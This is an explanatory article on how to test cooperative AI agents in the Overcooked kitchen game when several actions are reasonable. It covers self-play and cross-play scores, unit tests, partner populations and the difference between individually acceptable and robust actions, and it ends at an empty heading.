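# Testing cooperative AI agents when several actions are reasonable

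## Cooperative agents, their partners and the kitchen game used to test them

A cooperative agent is an AI system that shares a goal with at least one partner, which may be a person or another AI system. People judge the agent by what it and its partners achieve together. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two self-driving cars meet in a lane too narrow for both. Either car can pull into the waiting bay, as long as the other drives on.

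Cooperative agents are awkward to test when several actions would be good and the best one depends on what the partner does. A test that accepts only one action fails some good agents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) suggested listing a few "reasonable" behaviours for the situation and passing the agent if it does any of them. Someone must then decide what counts as reasonable, and this is harder for two actors whose actions must fit together than for one acting alone.

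### A task with two players and one reward

Formally, such a task runs in steps. At each step, the world is in some state $s$, and the agent under test and its partner simultaneously choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. The state and the two actions determine the reward $R(s, a_1, a_2)$, a single number that counts for both players, and the probability of each possible next state. Researchers call this a multiagent Markov decision process or, when the reward is shared, a cooperative Markov game.

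The history $h$ consists of all states up to the present one and all past actions of both players. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every history. The agent's policy is $\sigma_1$ and the partner's is $\sigma_2$ (many papers write $\pi$ for a policy).

An agent acting alone in a world it can fully see needs only the present state to choose well. Knott and colleagues point out that an agent with a partner also needs to consider the partner's past actions, because they are evidence of what the partner will do next. For example, the present state alone doesn't distinguish a partner who has left the keyboard from one who is about to move.

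The score of a pair of policies is the total reward they can expect over the $T$ steps of a game:

$$J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_{1,t},a_{2,t})\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the world and in both policies. Some papers also give later rewards slightly less weight.

### Why the best policy depends on the partner

The designer of an agent controls $\sigma_1$ but usually not $\sigma_2$. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem this creates with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. Pulling the third lever is the best policy with a partner who always pulls the third, but it earns nothing with a partner who always pulls the eighth, so the best lever can't be determined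 until the partner is specified.

Once $\sigma_2$ is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary one. The designer can treat the partner as part of the environment and search for the policy that earns the most there. That policy is a best response:

$$BR(\sigma_2)=\arg\max_{\sigma_1}J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

An agent may have several best responses to a partner. If the partner pulls a lever at random, every lever earns 0.1 on average, so every policy is a best response.

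A designer who does not know the partner can average over a population $\mathcal{P}$ of possible partners and maximise $\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_2\sim\mathcal{P}}[J(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)]$, as Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) do in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. There is then a best policy again, but which policy is best depends on the population the designer chose.

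In a coordination game, such as the lever game, players do well only if their actions fit together, and more than one combination fits. A convention is a combination that a group has come to expect, such as everyone driving on the left.

A wrong guess about the other player can do more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) compare two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, an AI that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an AI that plans for a perfect partner aims for 8 points but gets 1, the worst possible outcome, when the human makes a mistake. They offer this as a reason that training methods that produced champions at Go and StarCraft do not necessarily produce good teammates.

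### Self-play and cross-play

The main such method is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself to find the pair $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ with the highest $J$. In the lever game, self-play can settle on any matching pair, and a second run from a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random choices) may settle on a different lever.

Hu and colleagues tried a version in which nine levers were worth 1 point each and the tenth was worth 0.9. Self-play agents scored the full point with their own training partners but failed entirely with agents from other runs. Two strangers choosing at random among the nine identical levers would match one time in nine, averaging about 0.11 points. Their proposed method, other-play, trains an agent against randomly relabelled versions of its partner. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever, the only one a stranger could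 single out, and scored 0.9 with agents from other other-play runs.

Pairing separately trained agents in this way is cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula. If run $k$ produces the pair $(\sigma_1^k,\sigma_2^k)$, the cross-play score of runs $k$ and $l$ is

$$XP(k,l)=\tfrac12\left[J(\sigma_1^k,\sigma_2^l)+J(\sigma_1^l,\sigma_2^k)\right]$$

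so that each run supplies each seat once. Averaging over all pairs of different runs gives the cross-play score of the method, and averaging $XP(k,k)$ gives its self-play score. A large gap between the two means that the agents lean on habits they share only with their training partners.

Agents that differ only in their random seed are still fairly similar to each other. To check how much this matters, Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies from 22 variants of one program for the cooperative game Yokai. They dropped the 11 variants that played badly even with themselves and paired the rest. Pairs from different variants averaged 4.85 points and pairs from the same variant 4.89, a difference well within the error. For one training method in one game, this supports testing agents with partners that differ only in their seed. It doesn't show how well such cross-play substitutes for testing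 with a human partner, who differs from an agent in more than its training settings.

### The Overcooked-AI kitchen

Much of the experimental work uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it to study coordination with unfamiliar partners.

Two cooks move on a small grid. At each time step, a cook can go up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with the tile it faces. Interacting picks up an onion or a dish from an unlimited supply, puts an object on a counter, or drops an onion into a pot. Three onions fill a pot, and the soup then takes 20 steps to cook. A cook collects the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and nothing else scores. Games in the original experiments lasted 400 steps. *On the Utility of External Agent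 Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) states that if both cooks step towards the same square, neither moves.

Releases of the game differ in how cooking starts. In the 2019 rules, the pot starts automatically when the third onion goes in, but yuelin301, a user who tested a late-2023 release, found that a cook had to start it (*Overcooked*). A test with a tight time limit could give different results under the two rules.

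The smallest kitchen, Cramped Room, has six floor squares. This map follows CoGrid's *Grid & Layouts*, with P for the pot, O for onions, D for dishes, S for the serving counter, # for plain counters and dots for floor:

```
# # P # #
O . . . O
# . . . #
# D # S #
```

Suppose a cook stands on the upper left floor square, facing the onions. It interacts to take one, moves right to the square below the pot, presses up to face the pot, and interacts again. The first onion is in the pot after four steps. The cook moves one step left to return to the onions, so each further onion takes five steps, and a cook working alone fills the pot at step 14. It can then fetch a dish and be back facing the pot at step 19, fifteen steps before the soup is ready. From there, the serving counter is three steps away: right, down, interact.

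A second cook can speed this up or get in the way. Only one floor square touches the pot. If both cooks take an onion at step 1 and head for that square at step 2, neither can move until one of them gives way, and it does not matter which. Trained agents can be poor at giving way. Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents take the three-step route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, although the way around was only one step longer.

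Cramped Room is one of five standard kitchens, each with its own difficulty. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen and measured their average points per game, first with their own training partners and then with each other.

| Kitchen | Difficulty | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Little floor, easy to collide | 259 | 257 |
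| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel round one loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them | 163 | 59 |

Clashing conventions are one explanation for the low scores in the last three rows. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can move clockwise or counterclockwise. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents could usually handle only one direction in each part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

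Gessler and colleagues argue that most of the gap arises instead because a partner with slightly different timing or movement leads the game into states that the agent never saw in training, where it fails. They retrained the agents from starting states collected in games between mismatched pairs, still without letting two different agents train together. Cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination, from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. Unfamiliar states therefore explain much of the gap, but their claim that retraining nearly closes it in every kitchen looks too strong, since gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained.

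### An onion or a dish

One situation in this kitchen is a simple example of the testing problem. A pot needs an onion, and somebody will soon need a dish to serve the soup. The agent's hands are empty, so it could reasonably fetch either.

If the partner already holds a dish, the agent should fetch the onion. Knott and colleagues use this as an example of a clear case, in which the right action doesn't depend on how the partner plays. If the partner holds nothing, they write, fetching either the onion or the dish can be right, depending on the partner's style and preferences. Some people like to serve and will go for the dish, which leaves the onion to the agent. Others keep loading pots and leave the dish to the agent. When only one soup is cooking, one trip is wasted if both players fetch a dish. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025)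 lists this redundancy among the things players should avoid.

Carroll and colleagues had already described a similar situation. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. Given the floor plan, it would be most efficient for the person to bring an onion and the agent to serve, but the person seems to be going for a dish. An agent that assumes its partner is perfect keeps walking to its own dish supply, and nobody fills the pot.

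Agents can learn to base such choices on their partner. Zhang and colleagues examined one of their trained agents in a single Coordination Ring state, where it held an onion and could reach two pots. With a well-trained partner, it mostly used the nearer pot, which still needed another onion from the partner, but with a partner from an early stage of training, it preferred the upper pot, where its own onion was the last one needed. A test that accepted only one of those pots would have failed the agent with one of these partners.

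### Robustness, and what makes up a test

Robustness here means doing well in situations and with partners that the agent did not meet in training. An agent can cope with new situations but not new partners, or the reverse. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in unfamiliar kitchens and with unfamiliar partners, and found that the training methods it tried mostly failed.

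Zhang and colleagues later got better results by training one agent with a population of partners across many generated kitchens. With 73 human players, it outscored the five other methods they compared. They also tried a simpler task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play across many environments handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner. When the partner was also new, it earned about half as much as the agent trained with a population.

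A robustness test consists of a starting situation, a partner and a pass criterion. The criterion is a yes-or-no rule about what the agent does next, usually within a time limit. In the clear version of the example, the partner is holding a dish, and the agent passes if it picks up an onion and puts it in the pot in time. The same criterion works badly when the partner's hands are empty, because an agent fails if it goes to get a dish while the partner walks to the onions.

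Specifying the partner doesn't solve this. A fixed $\sigma_2$ has a best response that the tester could require, but the tester knows $\sigma_2$ and the agent does not. At the first step the agent has seen none of the partner's actions, so it would have to guess, and a reasonable guess can turn out wrong. Knott and colleagues found such ambiguous situations fairly rare and left them out of their tests.

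## Unit tests compared with average scores

The proposal to accept any of several reasonable behaviours came out of a project that tested agents in situations with one clearly right response. Knott and colleagues wanted to know how agents trained to play the cooking game Overcooked handle unusual situations, and they doubted that average reward would show this. A failure in one game out of several hundred barely changes the average, but it will happen often once many people use the agent.

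Testing the agents with people did not solve the problem, because people in early experiments differed so much that only a very large sample would have given a clear result. Even a large study misses most rare situations. Using a computer search to find situations in which the agent fails is also hard here. If the search controls the partner, it can make the partner block the serving counter for the whole game, so that no agent can score.

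"Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents" uses unit tests, instead of relying on average scores, to evaluate agents in the cooking game Overcooked. Programmers use unit tests to check software. They write down a difficult input and the correct output, then run the program and compare its output with the correct one. For a cooperative agent, the input is the state of the kitchen and the partner's behaviour, and either can be difficult.

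### The tests

Knott and colleagues sorted their tests into three categories. In a state test, the kitchen is in an unusual state and the right response is roughly the same with any partner. In a partner test, the right response depends on what kind of partner the agent has, but the agent can find it without any history. In a memory test, the agent can recognise the kind of partner only from the partner's past actions.

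| Category | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup stands on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | An onion or dish that the agent needs lies on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent holds the wrong object for the circumstances | Put it on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and keep playing as normal |
| State | An unlikely number of objects lie on the counters | Play as normal |
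| Partner | The partner blocks the supply of an object the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object on a counter |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| Memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's jobs |
| Memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's jobs |

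Their method for writing such tests has three steps. The designers first think of different kinds of situations, such as a soup that nobody has delivered or a partner who has just started to learn the game. They then turn each into one or two concrete cases in which the right behaviour would be obvious to a person with enough time to plan, and set a time limit. Finally, they watch trained agents play, and play with them in deliberately odd ways, to find situations they had not thought of.

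Each test case needs several versions, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places. Ordinary software rarely needs this, but a trained agent may pass a test when it starts on one square and fail when it starts on the next.

### What the tests and the scores showed

Knott and colleagues developed the method on the standard kitchens, then designed four new ones in case the tests suited only the originals. Bottleneck has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, and Room is a large open space. In Center Objects, the shortest route for carrying things runs through the middle, which usually has space for only one cook. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to reach but hard to get around.

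They trained each kind of agent from five random seeds, ran each test 50 times and recorded how often the agents passed. For comparison, they measured validation reward, the average reward with 20 simulated partners that the agents had not trained with. Ten of these partners were imitation models, neural networks trained to copy recorded human play. The other ten were versions of a hand-built planner. The planner lists the jobs that need doing, picks one and works out the moves, and its settings can be adjusted to mimic human traits such as pausing to think.

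No trained agent scored above 65% on the tests. The planner was also run with its most capable settings to check that the tests were passable. The table shows its scores, along with those of a planner fitted to human play and of the best imitation models.

| Agent | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | – |
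| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Imitation model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The lower two rows are probably the best argument for the tests. The fitted planner and the imitation model are only 6 points apart in validation reward, yet the planner passes nearly four times as many state tests. An imitation model learns what to do in states like those in its recordings, and Knott and colleagues had only 28 to 31 recorded games per kitchen to divide between training and validation partners. The model can play an ordinary game fairly well without having learned what to do when a counter is full of dishes.

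Some agents started their training games from states in recorded human games instead of always from the normal opening. This raised their test scores in nearly every category, but validation reward stayed level for agents trained with imitation models and fell for those trained with planners. The split is different in the shorter published version by Knott and colleagues, where reward was level for agents trained with one simulated partner and lower for those trained with 20. Reward did not rise in either version, so a developer who looked only at reward would have dropped the change.

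One exception was Center Pots, where varied starts lowered the partner-test scores of agents trained with planners. The loss of reward is not a general rule either, since Gessler and colleagues later made a similar change and got large gains in cross-play.

By contrast, training with a mixture of ten imitation models and ten planners produced more validation reward than training with imitation models alone, but about the same test scores. The whole gain in reward came from one kitchen, Bottleneck. Knott and colleagues think the reward was higher because the validation partners were the same mixture, so the agents had practised with both types. An average over partners therefore depends heavily on how closely those partners resemble the ones in training.

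Unit tests and average scores sometimes agreed. Training with 20 imitation models instead of one improved both, while training with 20 planners instead of one mostly improved neither.

### Passing a memory test without memory

The planner scored 75% on the memory tests even though it has almost no memory. It uses history only to detect when it has been stuck for a while, and then moves at random to get free. Knott and colleagues didn't expect this to help much and had predicted that the planner would do badly. They took the high score as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour in general.

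A likely explanation is that many of the memory tests don't require memory. In one example, the partner has left the keyboard and the agent should deliver a soup itself. When the planner takes its partner into account, it checks whether the partner is holding something useful or has a useful object in view. If not, it treats the partner as having no job and every job as its own. It would then deliver the soup without detecting that the partner had gone, and so would an agent that ignores its partners.

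Pairs of tests could separate these cases. Suppose that two tests begin in exactly the same state, with a soup that either cook could take. In one, the partner has been working steadily and the agent should leave the soup to it. In the other, the partner has not moved for 50 steps and the agent should take the soup. If the next action decides the result, an agent without memory takes the soup with the same probability $p$ in both tests, and its average score is

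$$\tfrac12\left[(1-p)+p\right]=\tfrac12$$

whatever $p$ is. A score of 75% on such pairs would be evidence of memory.

### How clear the clear situations are

Knott and colleagues describe the correct behaviour in all their tests as unambiguous. This is convincing for some of them. If a stubborn partner is carrying a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent has to move, because the partner won't.

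In other tests, the right action depends more on the details. Suppose the agent is holding a dish while the pot still lacks an onion. Putting the dish down to fetch the onion is right if nobody else will bring it. If the partner is about to bring one, the agent may do better to keep the dish, since the soup will need it 20 steps later. When both cooks hold a dish and the partner is closer to the soup, the agent could keep its own for a second pot. A partner who acts at random looks much like a clumsy beginner for the first few steps, so how soon the agent should take over is partly a matter of judgement.

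A tester who uses the criterion "play as normal" accepts a range of behaviours, because an agent can play normally by fetching any of several objects along any of several routes. Most of the tests have a clear required outcome but leave open the actions that lead to it.

The planner's failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Even at its most capable, it failed 14% of the state tests. Some of those failures may be real mistakes and others may be sensible actions that the tests' criteria left out, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. Giving the tests to skilled human players would help, because a test that several of them fail probably has a bad criterion.

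Knott and colleagues found few ambiguous situations, but they were looking for clear ones. In a poster, they describe the first step of their method as identifying situations "in which desired agent behavior is clear". The small number of ambiguous situations they found is therefore weak evidence of how often ambiguity arises in play.

There are signs that agents often face several reasonable actions. Zhang and colleagues compared how a group of self-play agents trained by the same method acted in identical situations. In the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion, some preferred to go up and travel clockwise while others preferred to go right. Below one of the pots in Counter Circuit, some preferred to walk on and others to turn to the pot. Two selected examples can't show how often this happens, but neither situation is unusual. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic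 Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes the same thing in a version of the game with chopping and several ingredients, where many different joint plans earn similar rewards and success depends on conventions.

### Three assumptions behind the proposal

Knott and colleagues could leave out ambiguous situations because the agents of 2021 did so badly on the clear ones. They expected that better agents might need to be tested on ambiguous situations too, and proposed a way to do this, but left it to future work.

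The behaviours that a tester counts as a pass form an acceptable set. It can depend on the history $h$, so one can write it as $A(h)$, and the agent passes if its observed behaviour $b$ belongs to $A(h)$. The proposal then rests on three assumptions:

1. The tester can identify the reasonable behaviours.
2. The tester can recognise them when they occur.
3. Each of them is good enough, whichever one the agent picks.

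Identifying the reasonable actions is harder than the onion-or-dish example suggests. In a cramped kitchen, stepping aside so that the partner can reach the pot may be more useful than fetching an onion or a dish. If the list of acceptable actions omits stepping aside, the test can mark good behaviour as wrong, which is a false failure. If the tester adds "step aside" and "wait" without conditions, an agent that never does any work can pass, which is a false pass.

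Whether a tester can identify what an agent is fetching depends on how long the tester watches. In Cramped Room, an agent with empty hands on the square below the pot can pick up an onion in two steps (left, interact) or a dish in three (left, down, interact). Both routes start with the same move, so the tester can't tell them apart after one step. A limit of two steps fails every agent that goes for the dish. A longer limit gives the partner time to act, which may give the agent good reason to change its plan. An agent that starts towards the dishes, sees its partner take one and turns back for an onion has behaved well, but a tester who records only its first move would count it as fetching a dish.

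The remaining assumption, that any action on the list will do, is safe when the choice makes no difference, for example between two equally long routes with the partner far away. It is doubtful when the agent's choice has to fit the partner's. Suppose the list includes fetching an onion and fetching a dish, and the agent always fetches a dish. It passes every time, even when its partner was already on the way to get one. A tester can treat a list of good actions as a list of good outcomes when there is only one agent, but with two agents the outcome also depends on what the other one does.

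### Average reward with unseen partners

Most evaluations from 2025 and 2026 avoid these difficulties by scoring whole games instead of individual decisions. The agent plays with partners it has not trained with, and the evaluator averages the reward. If the agent and its partner both fetch a dish, the wasted trip lowers the score, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which of them should fetch the onion.

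The result depends on the partners. In cross-play, all the agents may have settled on the same habit. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that a method whose agents always travel clockwise gets high cross-play scores even though those agents can't work with anyone else. Imitation models don't fully behave like people, and partners that act at random are varied but not skilled.

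Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, proposed a way to construct a better set of partners, which several later studies use. They give each candidate partner tastes of its own by adding a bonus or penalty for certain events to the ordinary reward $R$:

$$r_w(s,a_1,a_2)=R(s,a_1,a_2)+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $\phi_j$ indicates whether event $j$ has occurred, such as someone picking up a dish, and $w_j$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. Limits on the size and number of the weights rule out very strange preferences, and the ordinary reward keeps the partner from sabotaging the game. Each candidate trains with a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward and so learns an approximate best response to the candidate.

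The next step is to choose a varied subset of the candidates. Wang and colleagues compare the best responses instead of the partners, because two partners can look quite different and still require the same behaviour from the agent. They describe each best response by a list $\theta_i$ of how often each event occurs in its games, calculate the similarities $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$, and favour subsets for which the determinant of $K$ is large. If two best responses have identical counts, two rows of $K$ are equal and the determinant is zero, so the method avoids picking both.

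Partners with different rewards are useful for testing. A partner with a bonus for dishes and a penalty for onions resembles the person who likes to serve, and one with the opposite rewards resembles the person who keeps loading pots. An agent that always fetches the same object will do badly with one of them.

Wang and colleagues also object to plain averages because a clumsy partner scores low with any agent. Their measure compares the agent's performance with that of the approximate best response to the same partner.

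Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. For a version of Counter Circuit in which each cook sees only the nearby squares, they trained 60 candidate partners and selected 12. Each agent under test played five games with every partner in each of the two starting positions, 120 games in all. They reported a plain average reward of 402 points for their own agent, PIP, against 350 and 326 for agents trained by two earlier methods, GAMMA and GOAT.

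Some studies add a particular difficulty to the games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) swaps the partner for one with different preferences halfway through. A version of the agent that assumed a fixed type of partner failed to adjust and earned less reward in the second half. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) adds increasing amounts of noise to the partner's behaviour and measures what share of the original reward remains. Like unit tests, these designs check for a specific weakness, but they still score the agent by its reward.

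An agent that leaves the work to its partner can still earn a high average reward. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports an agent that learned to do this after training with a pool of self-play partners. It earned relatively little when paired with agents like itself, a sign that it had been relying on its partners. The test with a stationary partner checks for this fault directly.

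Averages from different studies are also hard to compare. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Forced Coordination, self-play agents averaged 200 points with their own training partners and 10 in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues measured 199 and 138. Both studies used ten seeds. Since the two groups of agents did about equally well with their own partners, some detail of training must have made one group far less compatible with partners they hadn't trained with.

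### Studies with people

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for the Counter Circuit kitchen and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with several agents in random order and rated each agent afterwards. E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen with a partner that sometimes acted at random, scored the most points. Jha and colleagues' own agents, which had trained in many generated kitchens, scored fewer points than E3T, but people rated them higher. The version without extra training in the test kitchen collided with people least often. The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts to a person can lose points when the person's strategy is poor.

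An agent's partner may think giving way is the better choice even though it scores worse. This matters to anyone deciding which actions are reasonable.

In other studies, average scores agree with people's ratings. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play one two-minute game with each of three agents in a burrito-making variant of the kitchen game. PIP averaged 476 points, GOAT 370 and GAMMA 356, and 48 of the 66 people preferred PIP. GOAT scored slightly higher than GAMMA but got lower ratings in all six categories. This is only weak evidence that scores and ratings conflict, because the gap between the two scores is smaller than the standard error of either average. In a study with 40 people by Kang and colleagues, the agent with the highest score also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for smooth teamwork.

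People notice things that a short test doesn't cover. An agent passes the blocking test if it moves aside within the time limit, but a person who has had to wait for it twenty times in one game may still find it infuriating. Zhang and colleagues asked their 73 participants whether the agent frequently got in their way.

People also hide agents' faults by compensating for them. Those who played with Carroll and colleagues' agents gave way when the agents did not, and the team's reward then includes a delivery that the person rescued. A study also cannot easily put many people in the same rare situation. Suppose an agent breaks down in a situation that arises in one game out of 200. A run of 120 games has a 55% chance of never reaching it ($0.995^{120}\approx0.55$). If it comes up once and the team loses all its points for that game, the average falls by less than 1%, whereas the standard error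 of PIP's score with people was nearly 5%. A unit test can start the agent in that situation 50 times.

An agent could pass all of Knott and colleagues' tests and still travel round Coordination Ring in a direction that conflicts with its partner's, or regularly fetch a second dish when the pot needs an onion. These clashes lower the average reward, but the average doesn't show which decisions caused them.

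## Actions that are right alone but wrong together

Any reasonable behaviour is good enough in some situations but not in others. A cook with two equally long routes to a shelf can take either if the partner is far away, but in the Coordination Ring kitchen the same kind of choice can make the two cooks meet head-on. A tester who watches only the agent would miss this difference, because in both cases the cook takes one of two good routes.

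### Good pairs and good actions

Qi and colleagues give definitions that separate these cases. They start from pairs of actions instead of single ones. For each history $h$, the joint acceptable set $G(h)$ contains the pairs $(a_1,a_2)$ that count as good. (They write it $\pi(h)$ and take the idea from older work on strategies that permit several actions.)

An action is individually acceptable if at least one action by the partner would complete a good pair:

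$$A_1(h)=\{a_1 : (a_1,a_2)\in G(h)\text{ for some }a_2\}$$

An action is robust if it completes a good pair whichever acceptable action the partner chooses:

$$A_1^{\text{rob}}(h)=\{a_1 : (a_1,a_2)\in G(h)\text{ for every }a_2\in A_2(h)\}$$

The partner's sets $A_2(h)$ and $A_2^{\text{rob}}(h)$ are defined the same way. If $G(h)$ contains at least one pair, every robust action is also individually acceptable, but the reverse is often false.

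Knott and colleagues call fetching an onion or a dish correct because each suits some kind of partner, so their "reasonable" behaviours are most naturally read as the individually acceptable ones. Whether individual acceptability is enough depends on the shape of $G(h)$. Both actors may have robust actions, or only one, or neither. Here is a kitchen example of each case.

| Situation | Good pairs | Robust actions |
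|---|---|---|
| Each cook has two routes, and the routes never cross | All of them | Every route, for both cooks |
| Both cooks want the square below the pot, and each can go or wait a step | All except both going | Waiting, for both cooks |
| The agent takes an onion to the left or right pot. The partner takes a dish to one of the pots or stands between them | The partner is at the agent's pot or between the pots | Standing between the pots, for the partner only |
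| The team needs one onion and one dish, and each cook can fetch one object | The two in which they fetch different things | None |

In the second row, waiting is robust only if the tester accepts a step in which both cooks wait. If a stricter tester removes that pair, neither cook has a robust action. The set of good pairs can also change with the history. Both cooks waiting once may be fine, but after they have both waited for ten steps, the tester should no longer count it as good.

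### Two robots and two charging bays

The main example in Qi and colleagues has no robust action. Two robots start together in a middle zone, with one charging bay to the left and another to the right. Each bay has room for one robot. The robots choose at the same moment, and neither knows what the other will do. The good pairs are

$$G=\{(\text{left},\text{right}),\ (\text{right},\text{left})\}$$

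Moving left or right is individually acceptable, because both robots would get a bay if the partner moved the other way. Staying in the middle is not acceptable, because no move by the partner would then give both robots a bay. Neither moving left nor moving right is robust, since each fails if the partner makes the same move, so neither robot can guarantee success on its own.

A test that accepts either move checks only that the robot moves. It passes each of two robots that always go left, even though the two can never charge at the same time.

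Two identical robots will act alike here if they see the same thing and their program always picks the same action in the same situation. They can only both go left, both go right or both stay put, and none of these is good. No program of this kind avoids the problem, but choosing at random helps. Two robots that each toss a coin succeed half the time, so they need two attempts on average if they can go back and try again. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method from 1999, in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they happen to coordinate.

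Qi and colleagues believe that real vehicles have already run into this problem. They cite reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking each other in parking lots and at narrow junctions without signals. They argue that cars with the same software can't take different roles when their situations are symmetric. This explanation is plausible, but the reports are two news videos from 2024, which can't establish what the software was doing.

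The simulation is better evidence that acceptable strategies can be incompatible. Two vehicles meet in the narrow lane with the waiting bay, and they can pass using either of two solutions, A and B, which reverse their roles. Two of the tested strategies always follow one solution. Under a priority rule, the vehicle farther from the contested stretch gives way.

In their own strategy, both vehicles start out undecided. Each vehicle keeps a number for how strongly it favours one role, estimates the other vehicle's preference from its motion, and shifts its own number the opposite way. The undecided state is unstable, so a small difference between the vehicles grows until they have taken opposite roles. The table gives the percentage of successful encounters over 100 runs for each pairing.

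| Vehicle 1 | Always A | Always B | Priority rule | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Always B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A vehicle that always follows A and one that always follows B would both pass a test that judges each vehicle's actions separately, since each plays its part in a good solution, but they fail every time they are paired. Testing an agent with a copy of itself doesn't reveal this, because both fixed strategies score 100% with their own copies. Even the priority rule fails with its copy in about a quarter of runs, because noise and delays can cause the vehicles to compute different orders of priority when they are almost equally close.

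The adaptive strategy's perfect scores depend on strong assumptions. Both vehicles know which pairs of actions are good, and the other vehicle is always willing to take part in one of them. The method also handles only two agents and choices between two options.

### The onion and the dish as a payoff table

The choice between an onion and a dish can have the same structure as the charging bays. Suppose two empty-handed cooks are standing next to a pot that needs one more onion, with 50 steps left in the game. The kitchen is large, so fetching either object takes 25 steps round trip, but the serving counter is right beside the pot. As usual, the soup cooks for 20 steps and earns 20 points.

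If the cooks fetch different objects, the soup is ready at step 45 and they can serve it. If both fetch an onion, the earliest that anyone can bring a dish is step 50, when the game is over. If both fetch a dish, the last onion doesn't arrive until step 50. Treating each cook's choice as final, the payoffs are:

| | Partner fetches an onion | Partner fetches a dish |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fetches an onion** | 0 | 20 |
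| **Agent fetches a dish** | 20 | 0 |

Both actions are individually acceptable and neither is robust. Now suppose the agent fetches an onion with probability $p$ and the partner does so with probability $q$, each without regard to the other. They fetch the same object with probability

$$P(\text{clash})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

| Agent's chance of choosing the onion | Partner's chance of choosing the onion | Clashes | Average points |
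|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 16.4 |
| 50% | Any | 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Every agent in this table always passes a test that accepts either object, but the team's average ranges from 0 to 20 points.

When an agent is paired with a copy of itself, $p=q$ and the copies clash with probability $1-2p(1-p)$, which is at least one half. They clash more often as $p$ gets closer to 0 or 1, so the consistency developers usually want in an agent makes the outcome worse here.

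The answer is different in Cramped Room, a smaller kitchen. If both cooks fetch an onion, one of them fills the pot, and there is still plenty of time to get a dish while the soup cooks. The spare onion can go into the next soup. If both fetch a dish, the soup can't start cooking until one of them puts the dish down and fetches an onion.

In Cramped Room, fetching the onion is right whatever the partner does, as long as the cooks don't get in each other's way at the pot, but fetching the dish is right only if the partner brings the onion. A tester who lists both actions as reasonable is correct about each one, but should look more closely at an agent that fetches the dish. To find out which action depends on the partner, the tester has to fill in the payoff table for the particular kitchen and the time remaining, because the general description "the pot needs an onion and somebody will need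 a dish" doesn't show it.

### Which lever a test should accept

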